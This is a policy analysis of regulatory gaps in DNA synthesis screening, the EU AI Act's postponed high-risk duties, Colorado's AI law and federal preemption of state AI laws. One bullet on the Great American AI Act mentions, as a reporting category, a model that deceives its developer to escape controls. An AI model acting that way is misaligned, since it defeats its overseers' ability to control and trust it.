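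NIST continued to work on ways to measure screening. In August 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) described NIST's benchmarks as maturing and recommended basing enforceable requirements on them. The technical work could continue without a new framework, but a supplier that did badly on a benchmark would have faced no consequence under federal policy.

### Was the old framework worth keeping?

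Critics considered the 2024 framework too weak even before the dispute over its status. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected to its reliance on self-attestation and wanted audits. In its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the group also asked Congress to write the grant condition into law and extend screening beyond federally funded research. It welcomed the requirement in Trump's order for legislative proposals.

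In 2024, OSTP hoped that private funders would adopt the requirements too. Texas A&M's rule suggests that wider adoption was realistic among large research universities, which may find one purchasing rule easier to manage than several. A company with no federal grants that wanted the cheapest supplier was less likely to follow the requirements. The original framework therefore had effects beyond its legal scope, but it had the least effect where no one was already inclined to screen.

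EBRC's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025), a comment from a research consortium, recommended reasonable ways of assessing screening and regular updates to the standards. A framework that is too strict slows legitimate research with false alarms, and a fixed list of dangerous sequences goes out of date.

The November 2026 policy addresses the complaint about self-attestation. It will require grantees to buy from "Adherent Suppliers" on a public list that HHS maintains with the Agriculture Department, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 nucleotides or more to a screening service that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

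NIST will test screening services and suppliers. The services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified service has not authorised. They may be used offline to a limited extent, under conditions that NIST has checked.

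The penalties are also heavier. A grantee that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life science grants for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole university. Compliance also becomes material to federal payments under the False Claims Act, so a university that takes grant money while breaking the rules could face a claim that it defrauded the government.

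Scientists mostly welcomed the change. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University calling the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress. But Endy doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected a heavy workload for university biosafety officers. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", so a shortage could leave grantees with a list of approved suppliers that is too short or comes too late.

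### A possible second gap

The new policy's requirements phase in over 340 days, so they will not all apply until about 11 October 2027. That is 889 days after Trump's order and 363 days after the stricter standards in the old framework were due.

The phase-in may have opened its own gap. According to CITI Program, which trains university staff in research rules, the policy has already replaced the 2024 framework but will supersede the relevant parts of the 2023 HHS guidance only once fully implemented. If so, the old purchase condition has lapsed while the voluntary guidance remains in place, and grantees could spend up to 340 days with no binding rule on suppliers except the terms already in their grants. Those terms name the 2024 framework, so agencies will need to amend them or accept attestations to a document they have replaced.

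### Bills to cover every buyer

Like its predecessor, the November policy applies only to recipients of federal research money, and a future president can change it. A statute could fix both weaknesses. According to ARI (2026), the Securing Gene Synthesis Act was the first bill to propose mandatory screening standards, and ten members of Congress, five from each party, have urged the White House in a letter to make screening mandatory. A House bill of July 2025, H.R. 4729, would write Trump's order into law (LegiPlex, *US Federal House Bill HB4729*, 2025). That would make the instructions harder to revoke, but officials would still have to carry them out.

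The campaign widened in June 2026, ten months after OSTP missed its deadline. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that life scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed the letter, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

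The suppliers' support makes commercial sense. A company that pays for careful screening is at a disadvantage against competitors that skip it, and a rule tied to federal grants removes that disadvantage for only part of the market. Hopkins treats industry support as one reason for the political momentum but warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. A law could, for example, set standards that established suppliers already meet and new ones can't afford. Hopkins also sees a risk of deadlock in Congress.

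A national law would apply only to suppliers that sell in the American market. Hopkins expects access to that market to push foreign suppliers towards screening, and the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have begun their own screening efforts.

Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, were pending in November 2026. NTI wants Congress to merge them into one law early in the session that opens in January 2027. NTI's version would cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, whoever the buyer is, and give the Commerce Department a year to issue binding rules. Even on this schedule, privately funded orders would have no mandatory screening until about early 2028.

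## The EU's postponed duties for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its duties for "high-risk" AI were due to start two years later. To postpone them, the European Commission needed the Parliament and the Council to amend the Act, whereas the US Commerce Department had set aside its chip rule by press release. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun. The postponement removed no protection that already applied, so there is a gap only in comparison with the planned rule.

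### What the Act demands

The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is stand-alone systems used in areas listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, education, employment, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. One example is a program that ranks job applicants. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts, if the AI is a safety component or the product itself and that law requires an outside body to check the product.

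Most duties fall on the provider, usually the system's developer. Providers must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, train it on suitable data and check that data for bias. They must write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and design the system so that people can oversee it. They must also assess whether the system meets the requirements before selling it, then monitor it and report serious incidents.

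Deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use the systems, must assign competent people to oversee them. If they use a stand-alone system to help make decisions about people, they must tell those people. Public bodies and some companies must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it.

### Why the standards mattered, and why they were late

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications, and European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow a standard, but authorities must presume that those that do meet the requirements it covers. Other companies have to work out for themselves what would satisfy an inspector.

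For some companies the lack of standards was a bigger obstacle. Most providers of stand-alone systems may assess their own compliance with or without standards. Providers of biometric systems may do so only if they have applied harmonised standards or substitutes adopted by the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a national authority. Some manufacturers of regulated products face a similar condition. In a country with neither standards nor an approved assessor, these companies might have had no lawful way to sell a new system.

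Two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021, three years before the Act was final. The standards were due by August 2025, but that year Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, reported that they would not be ready until 2026. The delay was partly because such committees work by consensus. The committee also had to address risks to fundamental rights, which product standards had rarely covered, while the legal text was still changing.

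In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets a new target of the last quarter of 2026, which was already too late for the duties to start in August. In November the Commission was still pressing for the "long-overdue" standards at a committee meeting in Copenhagen, according to a trade union account, CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

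Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* (2026) reports that the Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Several member states had still not named the bodies that would enforce the Act, although the deadline was August 2025.

### An amendment with six days to spare

The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Legislators then separated the AI part and fast-tracked it to finish before the August date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

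The postponement took effect six days before the original deadline of 2 August 2026. The Parliament adopted its first amendments on 26 March. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April but disagreed about the list of regulated products (Mondaq, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They reached a political agreement on 7 May, but it had no legal force, so the law still required companies to be ready by 2 August until the new regulation took effect 81 days later. The Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal.

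The legislators chose the three-day wait because the change was urgent. Under the default twenty-day wait, the amendment would have entered into force on 13 August, 11 days too late.

If the amendment had been late, the duties for stand-alone systems would have become binding automatically on 2 August. A provider that put a new system on the market without the required assessment would have broken the law and faced a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Countries that had not named an authority would have had nobody to impose the fine. Authorities elsewhere could have promised not to enforce the duties, but such a promise does not bind a court, and a rejected job applicant or a competitor might have relied on the breach in a lawsuit. Legislators could have tried to backdate the postponement, but EU courts accept retroactive laws only in exceptional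 cases.

AI in regulated products would not have been affected, because Article 113 of the original Act set 2 August 2027 as the start date for its duties. The law firm Cooley and DLA Piper's *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards* (2026) give the same date. The regulation's preamble is misleading on this point, since it gives 2 August 2026 as the initial date for all the high-risk duties.

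| Duty | Original date | Commission's proposal | Adopted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that support is ready; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the Commission confirms that support is ready; 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
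| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The high-risk duties are delayed by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for products. Cooley also lists 2030 as an extended deadline for public authorities, but that date was in the original Act. It appears in the article on systems already on the market, so a new system sold to a public authority after the duties begin should have to comply immediately.

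### Conditional or fixed start dates

Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun six months after the Commission decided that companies had adequate support, and the duties for products twelve months after. That support could include standards, guidelines or technical specifications written by the Commission itself. If no decision came in time, the duties would have begun on the final dates in the table.

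The legislators dropped the condition and kept the final dates, so the duties may start later than they would have under the proposal, but not earlier. If the Commission had confirmed on 31 December 2026 that support was adequate, stand-alone systems would have had to comply from 30 June 2027, about five months before the adopted date. Products would have had to comply about seven months before their adopted date.

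In exchange, companies know when the duties will apply. Under the proposal, a provider might have had only six months' notice, and the Commission would have had wide discretion over what counted as adequate. The EU's data protection bodies questioned whether a moveable deadline would undermine legal certainty, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*.

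If the standards are delayed again, the two methods produce the same result. Stand-alone systems must comply on 2 December 2027 with or without standards, unless legislators pass another amendment. The last amendment took 250 days, so at that pace the Commission would have to propose the next one by late March 2027. According to the regulation's preamble, the Commission should have guidance and other support ready in time, but the deadlines still apply if it doesn't. The Commission can also write common specifications to replace missing standards, and companies that follow them would get the same presumption of compliance.

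A condition with no final date would have spared companies from complying without standards, but it would also have let a slow committee postpone the law indefinitely. The final date is important because many of the experts on such committees work for companies that the standards will affect.

### What still applied and what was new

The amendment left in place the Act's bans on certain practices, including social scoring and, with some exceptions, emotion recognition at work and in schools. These bans have applied since February 2025. The duties for general-purpose models also kept their schedule. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, and organisations that publish deepfakes have had to label them. Providers of older generative systems got four extra months to add machine-readable marks to their output. This grace period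 does not cover the other transparency duties, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

The legislators added a ban that the Commission had not proposed. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or use an AI system to make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers the sale of general image generators if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no adequate safeguards.

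Other duties became lighter. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI; they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. The Commission had wanted to replace the original duty with one on itself and national governments. It had also proposed ending the requirement that providers register in a public database any system in a listed area that they decide is not high-risk. The legislators kept this requirement but simplified the registration.

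For AI in machinery, the amendment removes most of the AI Act's direct requirements and obliges the Commission to add equivalent ones to the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028, expressly to "avoid a legal gap". Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may follow the AI Act's standards. That covers a delay in the standards, but if the Commission is late with the requirements, the AI Act's detailed requirements will not apply in the meantime, although general machinery safety law still will.

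### Which laws protect people in the meantime

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions that significantly affect someone and are based solely on automated processing. Where it allows such a decision, the person affected can generally ask for human review. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. EU anti-discrimination directives apply to hiring whether a manager or a program rejects the applicant. Safety law for medical devices covers their software.

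Since 20 November 2026, new EU consumer credit rules have given applicants a right to human review when a lender assesses them automatically. Member states also had until 2 December 2026 to adopt a new directive that limits how delivery and ride-hailing platforms manage workers by algorithm. The EU's amendment confirms that data protection law still applies in full and that equality bodies keep their powers to request information from companies.

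Much of this law helps people only after something has gone wrong. The GDPR requires an assessment before some risky uses of personal data, but no general law yet makes the seller of a hiring tool test it for bias, document the results and keep logs. Without those records, a rejected applicant may struggle to show that the tool treated one group worse than another.

The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on a stand-alone high-risk system for a decision that significantly affects them. The legislators kept that article's original start date but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the right probably has no practical effect until December 2027.

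### Systems already on the market

The duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. The postponement therefore extends this exemption to every system that providers launch before 2 December 2027, as Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* explains.

The exemption covers a whole type and model once a single unit has been sold. A company that sells one copy of a hiring program in November 2027 can sell the same version to hundreds of employers in 2029 without assessing it under the Act, but a company that launches an identical program in January 2028 must comply in full. Providers therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline, which for products is 2 August 2028.

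How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. Developers update most AI software often. A new underlying model might well end the exemption, but a fix to the user interface would not. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Older systems for private buyers have no final deadline, so the effect of the delay could last much longer than 16 months.

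### The arguments over the delay

In July 2025, well before the Commission proposed a delay, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, published an open letter calling for a two-year pause. They argued mainly that companies could not prepare sensibly for rules that nobody had yet spelled out. The Commission agreed that late standards would raise costs, and estimated that its whole proposal could save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. It did not say how much of this would come from the delay.

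The Commission published no full impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no policy options to compare. That reasoning is hard to accept for the start dates, since legislators could have kept them, chosen a shorter delay or postponed only some of the duties.

EDPB and EDPS (2026), the EU's two data protection bodies, asked legislators to consider keeping the original timetable for at least some obligations, out of concern for people's rights while AI was changing so quickly. But according to ANSPDCP, Romania's data protection authority, the two bodies accepted that some reasons for the delay were "at least partially objective". DLA Piper reports that they wanted the shortest possible delay if legislators could not keep the timetable.

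Civil society groups were much more hostile. In November 2025, European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, and more than 100 other organisations called the planned omnibus a historic rollback of digital rights. Critics of the delay could also point out that the Act never made standards a condition of compliance, and that careful companies had already spent money to meet the original date.

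The case for postponing was strongest for the technical requirements on accuracy, data and cybersecurity, where an inspector and a company could honestly disagree about what was enough. The amendment also postponed the deployers' duties, for which the case was weakest. An employer does not need a European standard to tell applicants that software is helping to assess them, or to put a trained person in charge of it.

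### The liability law that was withdrawn

The postponed duties remain law and have a start date, but the AI Liability Directive was never adopted. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI sue for compensation. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it has not proposed a successor. The withdrawal ended no existing right, and people must still rely on each country's own rules on fault.

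The directive would have made those rules easier to use. A court could have ordered the provider or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it. If a claimant showed that the defendant had breached a relevant duty, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. Business groups had objected that the directive would add another layer to the AI Act. Axel Voss, who led the Parliament's work on it, argued that withdrawing it would leave legal uncertainty that would benefit large technology companies.

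The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers part of the same subject. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to products placed on the market after that date, while the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones, so there is no legal gap. The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must pay compensation if a defect causes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, or loss of data not used for work. Claimants do not have to prove fault. Courts can order disclosure of evidence and, in technically complex cases, presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

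A patient injured by a faulty AI system in a surgical robot could therefore bring a claim under the new directive, but a job applicant rejected by a biased program could not, because discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial losses are not by themselves grounds for a claim. The directive also makes manufacturers and others in the supply chain liable, not the employer or bank that uses the system. The withdrawn directive would have mattered most in cases like the applicant's, since stand-alone high-risk systems are mainly used to decide about jobs, loans, benefits and school places.

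The postponement also temporarily weakens the new directive. Under the directive, courts must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm suffered. Claimants cannot use the AI Act's high-risk requirements this way until those requirements apply, which for AI in medical devices means August 2028. They may never be able to use them against devices already on the market by then.

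## Colorado's AI law and the effort to override state laws

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in the United States and replaced it before its requirements took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the original, SB 24-205, on 17 May 2024. Its replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Trump administration and members of Congress have tried several times to override state AI laws, at first without proposing any federal duties in their place.

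### Three start dates and a lawsuit

SB 24-205 covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person, such as whether to offer a job, a loan or a home. Its main purpose was to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats or affects protected groups. Its requirements were due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

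Polis signed the law, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, he thought it created a "complex compliance regime" and wanted legislators to amend it. They tried and failed in the 2025 regular session and again in a special session that August, when they agreed only to delay the start date by 149 days, to 30 June 2026.

In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court to block the law. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, describes two constitutional claims, one based on the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the other on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. An obvious target for the equal protection claim was an exception in SB 24-205, under which using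 AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination did not count as discrimination. The Justice Department moved to join the case against Colorado.

Weiser and xAI then jointly asked the court to pause enforcement. The court agreed on 27 April, 64 days before the start date. Its order bars the attorney general from even opening an investigation into violations of SB 24-205, or of any law that replaced it in the same legislative session, if they occur no later than 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The injunction would block the law while the case continues.

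The order creates a firmer enforcement gap than the Commerce Department's press release on chip exports, because a later attorney general cannot drop it by changing policy. As worded, it also permanently bars enforcement against violations committed during the gap. If the court ruled on 1 March 2027, the attorney general could never pursue a company for ignoring SB 26-189 between 1 January and 15 March.

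Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May, 47 days before the old law would have taken effect. EPIC thought the changes might make some or all of xAI's claims moot. xAI's suit was still pending in October and enforcement was still suspended, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small AI news site.

### What the new law keeps and drops

| Duty | SB 24-205 (never applied) | SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) |
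|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | No successor |
| Run a risk management programme | Deployers | No successor |
| Assess each system's impact | Deployers | No successor |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers | No successor |
| Give deployers technical documentation | Developers | Developers |
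| Tell people that AI will help decide | Deployers | Deployers, who may use a prominent public notice |
| Explain an adverse decision | Deployers | Deployers, within 30 days |
| Let people correct wrong data | Deployers | Deployers |
| Offer human review of an adverse decision | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Any system meant to interact with consumers | Chatbots only, under a separate 2026 law |

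SB 26-189 drops the duties that would have required companies to look for discrimination before it harmed anyone. A rejected job applicant will learn that software was used in the decision and can ask a person to reconsider. But the law does not require the employer to check whether the software rejects one group more often than another, so the applicant may have no evidence of a pattern.

The new law sets stricter requirements for human review than the old one. The reviewer must have the authority and training to overrule the software, must look at the primary evidence and may not simply defer to the output. The law also sets out how courts should divide liability between developer and deployer in discrimination suits, and it voids contract terms that shift a company's liability for its own discrimination to the other party. Most health care organisations are exempt, and insurers that follow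 Colorado's separate law on algorithms generally count as compliant.

The gap is 334 days measured from the first planned start date and 185 days from the second. For the four duties that have no replacement, the gap has no end. Coloradans lost no protection they had in practice, because the state "never implemented" SB 24-205 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). State and federal discrimination law applied throughout, as did the Colorado Privacy Act, which lets people opt out of some automated decisions about loans, jobs and housing.

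### The attorney general's rules

SB 26-189 requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on the explanations that follow an adverse decision and on consumers' rights. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office filed a first draft on 11 August 2026 and a revised draft on 6 October. The rules were still not final at the public hearing on 26 October, 67 days before the law starts. Colorado rules normally take effect 20 days after publication, so unless the office publishes them by 12 December, the law will take effect before the rules do.

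The hardest question in the draft is which systems the law covers. An AI output must "materially influence" a decision, meaning it must affect the outcome and be more than a minor factor. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, the Colorado Department of Law asked for comments on two definitions of a minor factor. The first counts a factor as minor only if its effect is trivial, while under the second it may also be minor if other information played a significantly larger role.

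Suppose a loan officer reads an applicant's bank statements and tax returns, then sees an AI risk score that tips a close decision towards refusal. The first definition would cover the score, but under the second the bank could argue that the documents mattered far more, and the applicant might never receive an explanation. Federal agencies face a similar dispute over when AI is the "principal basis" for a decision.

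Business groups also want more time. Instead of a delay, Weiser's office offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) replies in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a statement does not bind future enforcement decisions. The objection has some merit, since Weiser's last term ends in January 2027. The Chamber asked that the duties start at least 12 months after the final rules, which would be late 2027 at the earliest. If that isn't possible, it wants the enforcement policy written into the rules. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules at the same hearing.

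### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Congress can preempt state law by statute. An agency can do so only under power Congress has given it, and a president has no general power to do so by executive order.

#### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. Senators considered shortening this to five years, then voted 99–1 in July to remove the provision. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts the provision's breadth with that of later proposals. The provision would have suspended state laws that "limit" or "restrict" AI while sparing those that made AI easier to adopt.

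The moratorium contained no federal safety or reporting duties, so for up to ten years developers would have had to follow only laws that apply to everyone, such as those on fraud and discrimination. Among Colorado's officials, Polis supported the moratorium, while Weiser was one of 40 attorneys general who opposed it. That November, Republicans in Congress tried to revive the idea, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

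#### The December 2025 order

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. It made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant programme. It also singled out Colorado's law on the grounds that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results.

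The order did not suspend any state law, so developers still had to obey state laws unless a court blocked them. If the task force defeated a state law in court, no federal duty would replace it.

The order also called for a statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

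Political pressure can stop a state AI law even without the legal power to override it. In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a law on the most advanced AI models. The bill died in the state senate after a letter from the administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The resulting gap can't be measured because the law never passed, but developers in Utah have fewer duties than they might have had.

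#### The White House framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a federal statute that would set a "minimally burdensome national standard". States would lose the power to regulate AI development, which the recommendations call "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. They also could not penalise developers for other people's illegal use of a model. States would keep general child-protection laws, including those against AI-generated abuse images.

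The framework has no legal force, so state laws continue to apply. If Congress followed it, the effect would depend on what the national standard required. The White House preferred to rely on existing agencies instead of creating an AI regulator, and those agencies have no specific rules on how developers train or test their models.

#### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made one of the first bipartisan attempts in Congress to combine an override of state laws with safety duties for developers. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to back a preemption bill, according to LawAI, a research institute on law and AI. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to take part.

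A discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, released on 4 June 2026, would bar states for three years after enactment from adopting or enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would preserve laws on the use of AI, laws of general application and the right to sue under common law.

The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the rules developers would face during those three years. Companies with revenue above $500 million would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. They and smaller developers would have to publish a report with each new advanced model and notify CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, of serious incidents. The deadlines for notification would match those in California's SB 53, usually 15 days. The largest developers would also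 have to hire licensed outside auditors. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also renew the lapsed law on sharing information about cyber threats.

These duties largely copy SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, so the draft would leave a much smaller gap than the moratorium. It would still leave some:

- Developers with revenue of $50 million or less would have no duties, although SB 53 covers them if they train a large enough model.
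- A model that deceived its developer to escape controls would no longer count as a reportable incident.
- The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents in New York would become 15 days in most cases.
- Large developers would no longer have to file details of their ownership with New York.

The draft would go beyond California and New York by requiring outside audits, but not until a year after enactment.

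Some laws would be hard to classify, such as a state chatbot law, an example given by the Future of Privacy Forum. A rule on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive as a rule on use, but a rule that requires developers to train or test chatbots differently before release might not. The federal duties cover only the most powerful models, so a suspended chatbot rule would have no federal substitute. States could enforce the rule again after the three years, because preemption does not repeal it.

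In July Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's core into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas the bill covers: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) mentions no expiry date for the override. It describes the clause as aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws are safe.

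The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write several of the detailed rules, including the minimum content of safety frameworks. If the override began at enactment and Commerce were late, developers would have to publish frameworks with no federal minimum in place, and states could not set their own. Officials took 549 days to complete the DNA screening policy that Trump had ordered within 90 days.

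### The net neutrality precedent

Net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all lawful traffic alike, is the closest precedent for a federal body withdrawing its own rules and trying to stop states from writing theirs.

In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) classified broadband as a telecommunications service, which let it regulate broadband providers much as it regulates telephone companies. It banned providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging for priority. In December 2017, under a chairman appointed by Trump, the FCC reclassified broadband as an information service, over which it has far less power. It repealed the bans and declared that states could not adopt their own.

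The repeal took effect on 11 June 2018. California passed a net neutrality law that September, and the Justice Department sued the day the governor signed it. California agreed not to enforce the law while a separate challenge to the repeal continued. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the repeal in *Mozilla v. FCC* but struck down the declaration against state laws.

Industry groups continued their own case against California's law, *ACA Connects v. Bonta*, arguing that the state had contradicted a federal decision to leave broadband lightly regulated. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against them in January 2022.

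The court reasoned that a federal agency can displace state law only by exercising regulatory authority that it has, so a preference for fewer rules was not enough. When the FCC reclassified broadband, it gave up the authority to impose net neutrality rules, and with it the authority to stop states from imposing them. The providers also pointed out that federal law forbids treating an information service like a telephone company, but the court read this as a limit on the FCC, not on the states. It also rejected the argument that Congress had reserved all regulation of interstate communications for the federal government.

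California won, but litigation delayed enforcement of its law until 25 March 2021, 1,018 days after the federal bans ended. In the meantime, Californians had no binding net neutrality rules, although Washington State residents had them under a state law that took effect in June 2018.

### How far the reasoning applies to AI

*ACA Connects* is most useful against attempts by the president or an agency to override state laws without Congress. The FCC could not block state rules after giving up its authority. No federal agency has ever had general authority over how companies develop AI models, so an agency that tried to block state AI laws would be in a weaker position than the FCC was.

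The FTC has a better argument than most agencies because it has power over deceptive practices. A state law that forced a company to deceive its customers would conflict with federal law. But the FTC would have to show that a particular state duty required deception, and a policy statement can't create a conflict that isn't in the statute. Its argument against Colorado's law also weakened when the state dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, since the remaining duties mainly require companies to disclose information.

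The *ACA Connects* precedent does not help Colorado against xAI's constitutional claims, because a state law that violates the First Amendment is invalid whether or not a federal rule exists. The task force can also argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce too heavily, a question the case did not settle.

The ruling also does not limit Congress, which can remove federal rules and forbid state ones at the same time. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out federal control of air fares and barred states from regulating them. A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws would probably have been valid on the same basis, even though it would have deliberately left a regulatory gap.

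*ACA Connects* also binds only federal courts in the Ninth Circuit, which covers much of the West. The Second Circuit used similar reasoning in 2024 to uphold a New York law on broadband prices for poor households. Colorado is in the Tenth Circuit, where judges may follow these rulings but don't have to.

### One standard or many

California and Colorado give supporters of a national standard a good example of the trouble that differing state laws cause. California's regulations on automated decisions and Colorado's law both take effect on 1 January 2027. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, California covers only businesses above certain sizes and only systems that replace human judgement, while Colorado covers organisations of any size, including non-profits, and systems that merely assist a decision. California requires businesses to offer either a way to opt out or a human appeal, with some exceptions,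 but Colorado requires human review only where commercially reasonable. An employer that uses one hiring tool in both states needs different notices and procedures for each.

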